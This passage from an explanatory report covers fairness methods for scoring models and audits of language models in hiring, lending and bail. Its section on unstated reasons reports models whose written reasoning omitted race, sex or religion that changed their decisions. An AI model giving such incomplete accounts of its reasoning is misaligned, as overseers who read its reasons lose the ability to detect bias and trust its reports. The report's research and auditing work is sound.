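where Ḡ is the average guess and k is how much x rises, on average, when G rises by one. This makes the average of every input equal across groups, and it is the smallest change, in average squared distance, that does so. A score that adds up weighted inputs then has the same average in every group as well. Applying the formula to a new person does not require knowing their group, because G depends only on the permitted inputs.

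In the bank example, G is 0.9 in the east and 0.1 in the west, and k is 1.25. The formula turns both addresses into 0.5, so the model can no longer use the address. This happens even if the address has a five-point effect of its own, which neutralising would have kept.

The guarantee covers only models that add up weighted inputs. In the example with contract phones, the groups already have the same averages, so erasure changes nothing. A decision tree could still identify everyone's group by splitting on address and then phone.

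### Altering a proxy instead of deleting it

The feature adjuster, which Sharma proposed together with the test for proxies described earlier, changes one input at a time. A lender might find that the length of an applicant's credit history reveals who is old. It could cap the longest histories at some maximum, so that the input still says something about creditworthiness but less about age. The adjuster finds such changes automatically, by adding a correction to the proxy:

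adjusted proxy = proxy + g(other inputs)

The builders train g to keep the corrections small and to keep down the group's share of people in the most revealing range of the adjusted input. They need to know people's groups during training but not afterwards.

In simulations, every input that had failed the proxy test passed after adjustment. In one range of the strongest proxy, 95 percent of people belonged to the group. Adjustment reduced this to 27 or 40 percent, depending on the type of model used for g. When the proxy was a strong predictor of the outcome, the adjusted version kept between 68 and 90 percent of the accuracy that would have been lost by deleting the proxy.

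Sharma also tried the adjuster on 2018 census data from California, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Low education was a proxy for belonging to the census category "some other race".

| Education input | Group's share in the most revealing range | AUC compared with removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | +0.0102 |
| Adjusted by a neural network | 16.1% | +0.0079 |
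| Adjusted by boosted trees | 15.4% | +0.0077 |
| Random noise added | 19.5% | −0.0003 |

The adjusted input kept about three-quarters of the benefit of including education, while random noise eliminated the benefit and hid the group less well. But education counted as a proxy only because Sharma set the required strength of evidence at 3. With the value of 19 used in the simulations, the threshold would have been about 72 percent, and education would have passed easily without adjustment.

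A more serious weakness is that the final model receives both the adjusted proxy and the other inputs that the adjuster used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original proxy. Together, the inputs therefore contain as much information about the group as before. This may partly explain why so little accuracy is lost. It also makes passing the test weak evidence that the model's scores no longer depend on the group. Sharma acknowledges that the method deals only with single inputs and that its legal status is unsettled.

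### What each method removes and what it costs

| Method | What it removes | When it needs people's groups | Measured cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralising | The forbidden input's weight, including the part that would shift to other inputs | Fitting | 0.02 points more missed court dates than deletion, with half released |
| Fitting to one group | The same, plus patterns found only in other groups | Fitting | 0.04 points more, in the same simulation |
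| Transforming inputs | All differences between groups in the inputs | Fitting and scoring | Slight, in Broward County |
| Adversarial training | Whatever the adversary can detect in the scores | Fitting | Depends on λ |
| Linear erasure | Differences between groups in average inputs | Fitting | Depends on how much of the useful information also predicts the group |
| Feature adjuster | A group's concentration in one range of one input | Fitting | About 0.002 in AUC, in the California data |

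Studies measured the methods' drawbacks on different data and with different measures, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. Sharma compared the adjuster with removing the input and with adding noise, but not with neutralising or adversarial training.

All six methods also depend on accurate information about people's groups. Yang and Dobbie point out that Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking applicants their race, so many lenders would have to estimate it. In the original bank example, suppose the bank's records misclassify a random tenth of each group. Neutralising would then give an eastern address 9.8 points, compared with zero if the records were accurate and 16 after deletion. Estimates based on surnames and addresses could do better or worse, because their errors are not random.

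## How can a model be limited in how it uses an input it keeps?

People sometimes object only to the direction of an input's effect. A law school may use applicants' grades, but few people would accept a score that drops when the grades get better. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, propose monotonicity constraints, which can prevent a score from falling as grades rise. The constraints are meant to enforce two duties: not to penalise people for good attributes, and to favour the less fortunate of two people who are otherwise alike. Wang and Gupta call the approach deontological because it sets rules for how a model treats each individual, whereas most fairness methods compare results for groups.

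Suppose a higher score f brings a benefit, such as a scholarship. Let z be an input that may only count in a person's favour, and let x stand for all the other inputs. The constraint is

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0

Under this constraint, raising z while nothing else changes can never lower the score. For an input that may only count against someone, the inequality is reversed. A score that ignores z also satisfies the constraint, because the two sides are then equal.

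### Better grades, lower scores

Wang and Gupta tried this on the records of 27,234 American law students. Their models, trained on 19,064 of these records, used only college grades (GPA) and law school admission test (LSAT) scores to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam.

A neural network rated some students lower for having better grades or test scores. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, it rated those with a GPA of 2.7 above those with a GPA of 3.5. Among students with a GPA of 2.5, it rated those with an LSAT score of 10 above those with a score of 15. Boosted trees made similar mistakes. An additive model, which adds up one curve per input, did too until Wang and Gupta constrained both curves to rise.

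| Model | Constraints | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 2 | 94.97% |
| Additive model | None | 94.89% |
| Neural network | None | 94.89% |
| Boosted trees | None | 94.80% |

These figures are only weak evidence that the constraints don't make the predictions worse. In the full dataset 94.86 percent of students passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been about as accurate as any of the models. The difference in accuracy between the two additive models is about four students out of the roughly 5,400 in the test. A measure of how well the models rank students, such as AUC, would have been more informative.

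Even among 19,064 students, some combinations of grades and test scores were rare. Suppose that at a certain LSAT score, 90 percent of students with a GPA of 3.5 pass and 85 percent of those with a GPA of 2.7 do. If the data contain ten students of each kind, there is a 24 percent chance that more of the students with lower grades pass. With 1,000 of each, the chance is less than one in 1,000. A flexible model can treat such accidents as real patterns. The constraint prevents this by giving the same score to values that would otherwise be in the wrong order, as it did for the conviction categories in the invented bail score.

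Larger datasets don't remove every reversal, however. Wang and Gupta point out that a big university that gave every student a GPA of 2.7 could produce one even in accurate records. In hospitals the cause is often treatment. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) describes intensive care records in which patients with a blood sodium level above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes once the level passed 150. The risk of death fell at very high sodium levels in all three datasets studied, the largest covering 76,540 hospital stays.

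### What does a constraint cost?

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) used five public datasets to compare credit models with and without constraints. The table shows the percentage drop in AUC for one widely used program. For the last column, Koklev deliberately constrained the inputs in the wrong direction, for example by requiring that higher income never lower the predicted risk of default.

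| Data | Past cases | Inputs constrained | Loss, sensible direction | Loss, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German borrowers | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

Sensible constraints do little harm to a model's predictions, especially in large datasets. The Polish data were the main exception, probably because Koklev constrained so many inputs with so few cases. There, the predicted probabilities worsened more than the ranking did, and their average squared error rose by about 13 percent.

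These results also cast doubt on Wang and Gupta's explanation for a loss of accuracy on the same Taiwanese data. They had constrained a model not to penalise people for paying their bills sooner. With all 24 inputs and six constraints, test accuracy fell from 82.02 to 80.86 percent, which they attributed to chance. The drop amounts to about 70 fewer correct predictions among 6,000 people, and Koklev found a small, statistically significant loss on these data with each of three programs.

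Koklev included the last column to test whether the chosen directions were sensible and to measure how much worse the predictions get when they are wrong, but the column also matters for ethics. A moral constraint that agrees with the general pattern in the data barely worsens predictions, because it mostly removes chance deviations from that pattern, while one that contradicts a strong pattern can make them much worse. A single moral constraint would usually have a smaller effect than these figures suggest, since Koklev reversed the directions of several inputs at once.

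### What the constraint does not ensure

The constraint compares people whose other inputs are identical, so group averages can still differ in the direction it forbids. Suppose a scholarship score must never be lower because an applicant went to a poorer school. The invented score below gives applicants from poorer schools ten extra points at every level of coursework. But 80 percent of applicants from richer schools have taken many advanced courses, compared with 20 percent of those from poorer schools.

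| | Few advanced courses | Many advanced courses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer school | 40 | 80 | 72 |
| Poorer school | 50 | 90 | 58 |

Every applicant from a poorer school scores higher than an otherwise identical applicant from a richer one, yet the poorer group's average is 14 points lower. Wang and Gupta prove that if scores are never negative, the richer group's average is at most C times the poorer group's, where C is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares at any level of the other inputs. Here C is 80/20 = 4 and the poorer group's average is 58, so the richer group's average can be at most 232. This bound is no help here because scores can't exceed 100.

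In practice, a constraint may still narrow the gap. Wang and Gupta used 619,327 funding requests from American teachers to predict which projects would succeed on a donation website. They required that a project's score never fall as the school's poverty or the number of students helped increased. The largest gap in favour of richer schools fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, with no loss of AUC. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, warns that a monotone score still needs a separate check for fairness, because the constraint doesn't control calibration or error rates in different groups.

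It is also hard to check whether a finished model satisfies the rule. One pair of people in the wrong order shows that it doesn't, but to confirm that it does, you have to establish that no such pair exists. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), which credits earlier work for the result, this problem is co-NP-complete for a common type of neural network, so there is probably no method that could check every large network quickly. It is safer to build the constraint in from the start, or to use a model simple enough to inspect.

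### Editing a curve by hand

Generalized additive models are simple in this way. They have the form

log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve that shows how much one input adds or subtracts at each of its values. The S-shaped curve of logistic regression converts the total into a probability. The invented bail score works much the same way, since its points for prior convictions form a curve with three steps. Anyone can plot such a curve, see where it looks wrong and redraw that part without changing the others.

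*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people do this without writing code. A doctor can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line or force it to rise. The program shows how the edit affects accuracy and which kinds of patients it affects most, and it keeps a log where the doctor can record the reason.

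A doctor on the team used it to edit a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model was trained on the records of 26,564 children. Its predicted risk dipped at several high temperatures for no medical reason, and the doctor worried that a child might die because their temperature fell into one of the dips. The doctor flattened one dip and forced the risk curve to rise through the others.

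Edits like these also depend on medical knowledge about which patterns to keep. The risk curve for breathing rate had a plateau where breathing was moderately fast. The doctor kept it because children in that range often have asthma or bronchiolitis and don't need sepsis treatment. Requiring that the curve never fall as breathing rate increased smoothed out the fluctuations but preserved the plateau, which a straight line would have erased.

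The team also edited the pneumonia model, in which the predicted risk of death dropped sharply after age 100. They raised the risk for these patients to the level of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in their sample and led the model to predict death for two more people who had survived. Accuracy on old records is a poor way to judge such an edit because those records contain the pattern that the doctors distrust.

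*Beyond the ATE* (2025) edited a model of how a treatment's effect changes with dose and time. It corrected a curve so that the treatment had no effect at the moment a patient received it, and found no significant loss in the model's performance.

### Was flattening the asthma effect enough?

The pneumonia model also rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because they had usually received intensive care. Having asthma lowered the predicted log-odds of death by 0.2. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes how a doctor could set this value to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction.

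Both papers on the program call this edit conservative, and it may be too cautious. In the invented numbers used earlier, 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20 percent would die without it, and 10 percent of other patients die. Flattening the effect raises the prediction for asthma patients from 5 to about 10 percent, which is still only half their risk if the hospital sent them home. Doctors can't get the right figure from the records, so they would have to get it from other evidence.

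Other inputs can have the same problem. Using the same pneumonia data, Lengerich and colleagues found that the odds of death were 20 percent lower for patients with asthma, 18 percent lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30 percent lower for those with a history of chest pain. In an additive model of the log-odds, these odds ratios multiply. After the asthma edit, the model would still predict odds of death more than 40 percent lower for a patient with all three conditions than for a similar patient with none of them (0.82 × 0.70 = 0.57).

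Correlated inputs can even undo a constraint. Rich Caruana, who worked on the pneumonia models, explains how in *Monotone models*, an online discussion among developers. Suppose two columns both record asthma, and the builders require that the first never lower the predicted risk. The fitting procedure can give the first column a weight of zero and the second a weight of −0.2. This satisfies the constraint, but asthma patients get the same score as they did without it. A column for inhaler prescriptions could have a similar but weaker effect.

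*ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the manual for InterpretML's free program for building additive models, recommends fitting the model without constraints and editing the curves afterwards. Setting an input's curve to zero after fitting is a form of neutralising, whereas a constraint that pushes its weight to zero during fitting works like exclusion.

Editing afterwards has weaknesses too. In the same discussion, a developer called Garve showed that when a dataset contains an exact copy of an input, the program splits the effect equally between the two, so flattening one would leave half the effect in place. Editing a single curve also does not change any terms that combine two inputs, such as asthma and age, according to InterpretML. Some developers preferred constraints during fitting because the other curves can then adjust, which should make the model more accurate. Caruana agreed that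 this is best when every input needs a constraint.

### Who chooses the direction?

Experts can disagree about which direction is right. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a loan model that gave people with almost no debt a slightly lower predicted chance of repaying than people with a little debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another participant left the curve alone, and one wanted to ask financial experts first.

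One participant also worried that anybody with access to a model could add whatever relationship they liked. Wang and colleagues accept that their program can't prevent harmful or malicious edits. They want to develop guidelines with experts and the people affected by edited models.

Software makes the choice of direction easy to overlook. In InterpretML's tutorial *Interpretable Classification*, one line of code forces the curve for age to rise. If the user doesn't specify a direction, the program chooses the one that matches the correlation in the data. That default is reasonable for removing accidental dips, but it picks the wrong direction when a duty requires the opposite of the correlation.

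Youth is the hardest case because it raises risk but lowers blame. Koklev advises leaving age unconstrained unless there is good evidence that its effect runs in one direction, which is sensible if the only goal is accurate prediction. Wang and Gupta instead mention the moral norm that a juvenile should not get a heavier penalty than an adult for the same crime.

Applying that norm to a risk score could have the odd result of removing age from it. Suppose the risk of a new arrest falls steadily with age, and a county requires that being younger never raise the score. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) expresses such rules as limits on the sign of each weight, and when the weight that best fits the data has the forbidden sign, the best permitted weight is zero. Age would then drop out of the score, as if the county had deleted it, and youth would not count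 in anyone's favour. The county could redraw the curve by hand so that youth lowered the score, but the score would then understate young people's risk.

A county could instead keep age in the risk estimate and apply the norm to the decision. It might detain older adults at an estimated risk of 40 percent or more, and people under 25 only at 50 percent or more. As long as youth added no more than ten percentage points to the estimate, a young defendant would not be detained if an older one with the same record would be released. The county would have to defend the ten-point difference openly, much as regulators had to choose which age group Regulation B would protect.

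## Can a language model be kept from using an input?

Most methods for restricting an input assume that the inputs are columns in a table. A language model is trained on huge amounts of text and takes text as input, so an employer can paste in a whole résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. The résumé has no column for race or sex to delete, neutralise or constrain, but the applicant's name, school, hobbies and way of writing may reveal both.

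Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo report that some American prosecutors' offices already use AI to draft charging documents. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Swapping the name

Economists have long tested employers by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. For each applicant, the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether to offer a telephone interview.

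Only pairs with different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. These are the gaps in percentage points for five of the models:

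| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

None of the models released between 2024 and April 2026 significantly favoured white applicants or men, and most favoured Black applicants, women or both. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers changed how they train models after 2023, but they didn't test this, and GPT-3.5-turbo was their only model from before 2024.

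A name swap can't detect a rule that disadvantages one group through facts that stay the same when the name changes. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a career break and accepts everyone else. If 30 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men have had a break, it accepts 70 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men. Changing the names would change none of its decisions, so the test would miss this difference.

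The test also misses the effect of wording. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models) estimate a salary for each. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and a few descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Every model's estimates were higher on average for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent.

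The researchers then paired male names with female descriptions, and female names with male descriptions, on 300 of the résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, which a name swap would have missed. Some of the descriptions' effect may be legitimate, since a technical lead and a people manager may do different jobs. Dialect is harder to defend as a reason for treating people differently. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English.

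A test on one task also does not show how a model will behave on another. DeepSeek models favoured women for interviews in one of these studies and gave the male versions higher salaries in the other. Bowen, Price and colleagues found in *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks* that a language model quoted Black mortgage applicants interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher on average, about the effect of a credit score 30 points lower. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) based the finding in its title on a credit prompt that kept applicants' finances identical and stated their race, sex, age, citizenship and education.

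The answer format can even make a model look biased when it isn't. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine models with downloadable weights to choose between equally qualified applicants. When the models had to pick one, they mostly chose whichever résumé came first, but the results looked like severe discrimination, with one group selected at only 39 percent of another's rate. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94 percent of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order effects were about as large as the demographic effects the researchers wanted to measure.

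### Redacting the file

An employer can exclude inputs from a résumé by redacting names, pronouns and similar details before giving it to a model. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the remaining details can still reveal ethnicity and gender. To 100 nameless résumés written for jobs in Singapore, they added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. Models could identify the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly.

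The researchers then had 18 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, compare each résumé with the same one without the additions. On average, the most successful group's win rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than the least successful group's. Résumés with the Chinese male details usually did best, and those with Indian or Malay details tended to do worst.

Languages seemed to reveal ethnicity. When the researchers removed the added details one type at a time, Gemini 3 Flash could still identify ethnicity until they removed the languages. But they always removed the languages last, so the test couldn't show what the other details reveal on their own. Chen and Xiao tested this with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney that all listed English as the only language. Their models still identified the applicant's background 76 percent of the time from descriptions of community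 work and interests. The models always succeeded with explicit clues, and their success with the faintest clues ranged from 9 to 69 percent.

An employer can automatically delete a list of languages, but to remove clues like these it would have to delete whole passages, including volunteer work that an applicant may want the employer to consider.

A model that can identify someone's background may still not use it. In Chen and Xiao's study, applicants from minority backgrounds scored within 0.13 points of Anglo applicants on a scale of 100. The Singapore result may differ because the languages themselves affected the decisions. When two résumés there differed only in a language, all four models tested chose the Chinese version most often. The Sydney test was also unlikely to find a difference in shortlisting, because every applicant met all the essential requirements and most models shortlisted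 everyone.

### Telling the model to ignore race

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to use the input. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Anthropic's Claude 2 short, invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. Adding a sentence saying that race, gender and age must not influence the decision greatly reduced the differences between groups.

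Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this success didn't carry over to more realistic prompts. They changed the names on real résumés and tried four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points. They then kept the instructions and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

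The gap disappeared when these three models reasoned before answering. It came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For this test, the researchers had to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.

The instruction failed partly because it is only more text in the prompt. It doesn't remove information about race from the model's calculations, and its effect depends on everything else the prompt contains. A test with short scenarios covers only a few of the prompts in which the instruction could appear.

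Nobody has established exactly why the company details mattered. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's praise of diversity was the cause, but the gap stayed about the same when they deleted that praise. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that the longer prompts moved more applicants close to the line between "yes" and "no", where a small influence can change the answer.

Telling a model to act like a fair-minded expert is no more reliable. When Keita and colleagues told their five models to act as senior recruiters with fairness training, all five still gave the male versions higher salaries. The gap was narrower than with the ordinary recruiter role in some models and wider in others.

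### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model itself. As a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them over many layers. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race. They then moved the activations for every text to the midpoint between the groups:

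new activations = old activations − (p − m) × u

Here p is the text's position along the direction and m is the midpoint. If texts about white people average 6 and texts about Black people average 2, the midpoint is 4. A résumé at 7 moves down by 3 and a résumé at 1 moves up by 3, so both end at 4. The researchers applied the edit to every word in every layer and made a similar one for sex.

The method resembles neutralising, because the model is trained with race present and everyone then gets the same value for it. Like linear erasure, it can leave behind information about race that is encoded nonlinearly.

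The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one. It also worked when a college, rather than a name, suggested an applicant's race. Before the edit, applicants without names were more likely to get an interview if they listed membership of an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, than if they listed one from Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the direction for race using a separate set of invented texts, so it seems to capture race more generally than a list of names would. An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, on two smaller models, removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

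After the edit, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. That test doesn't measure whether the edited models choose better or worse employees. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could use it on four models with downloadable weights but not on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. An employer that pays to use one of those three has to rely on the developer to make the edit.

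### Reasons the model leaves out

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it is not a reliable way to check for a forbidden input. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never acknowledged either one.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such unstated influences. One language model reads a few files and suggests facts that might matter, such as religion or a formal writing style. The program then makes two versions of many files, one with the fact and one without, and compares the tested model's decisions on them. It reports a fact that changes decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, and that the tested model cites in no more than 30 percent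 of the answers where the decision changed.

They applied the search to hiring, loans and university admissions, using Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Every model's decisions had at least one unstated influence. The effects were mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, and those involving sex or race always favoured women or minorities. The search also found influences that few people would have thought to test. Gemma 3 27B approved more loans for people who seemed proficient in English or wrote formally, and QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it.

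Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for members of minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12 percent of the answers where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as too large in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

The search can find only influences that the first model suggests, and rewriting a file may change more than the intended fact. When the researchers deliberately gave a model secret biases, the search found 85 percent of them.

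An explanation that doesn't mention race is therefore poor evidence that race had no effect. Mentioning race doesn't prove that it affected the decision, either. Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up applicants' demographics, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. An official who oversees a model by reading its reasons could approve many plausible explanations without noticing a pattern of bias. Someone has to change the demographic details in the files and compare the decisions to detect it.

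Asking a model to explain its decision doesn't reliably make the decision fairer either. In the Singapore study, the average gap between groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points when models had to explain their choices, though some models improved.

### What a points score would miss

The free text that makes a language model hard to restrict may also make it more accurate. Manchanda and colleagues found that bail magistrates cited details at hearings that were missing from the court's database, and a language model could read those details in the transcript. It might also recognise what Meehl called a broken leg, a rare fact that should override a statistical prediction, without having seen many past cases of one.

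In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) used seven language models to predict rearrest from 113 parole hearing transcripts. GPT-5, with no training for the task, did better than a conventional model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 recorded inputs. The sample is small, and GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its predictions.

*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a return to prison within three years could be predicted from over 200,000 short messages that residents of low-security correctional facilities wrote to each other as part of their therapy. Facts recorded before entry predicted a return hardly better than guessing. Adding numerical summaries of the messages from BERT, a small language model, raised the AUC to between 0.70 and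 0.72. But messages can also reveal a writer's background, and the AUC doesn't show how much of the gain came from such clues. Residents might write less honestly if they knew that their messages would be used to assess them.

The advantage seems to disappear without extra text. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) gave a language model only the usual table of facts about sentenced defendants, and the model's predictions added nothing useful. However, the facts predicted little in those data.

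Direct comparisons in bail, credit and hiring give mixed results:

- **Bail:** In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a language model would have made decisions less accurate, as replacing the judge with the risk score would.
- **Credit:** *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) found that language models with no special training predicted loan defaults less accurately than boosted trees, and combining the two didn't help much. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Credit Risk* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 almost matched boosted trees on Chilean consumer loans after further training for the task.
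- **Hiring:** *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) found that a specialised scoring model was more accurate than general language models and treated groups more equally, but its developers ran the comparison.

Another hiring result depended on collecting new information. In a randomised experiment reported in *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters saw a résumé and its score, while others also saw a report on an interview conducted by AI. Of the candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the report, 46 percent passed a later interview, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted by recruiters who didn't. The assessors in the later interview didn't know which group a candidate came from. The standard error of the difference was 8.5 percentage points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

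A model that is given the whole case file may still give no weight to information a judge would consider. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic description of the defendant influenced the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's. Disregarding the description was correct because the law made sympathy irrelevant to that appeal, but it could be a fault at a sentencing hearing, where the law may allow mercy.
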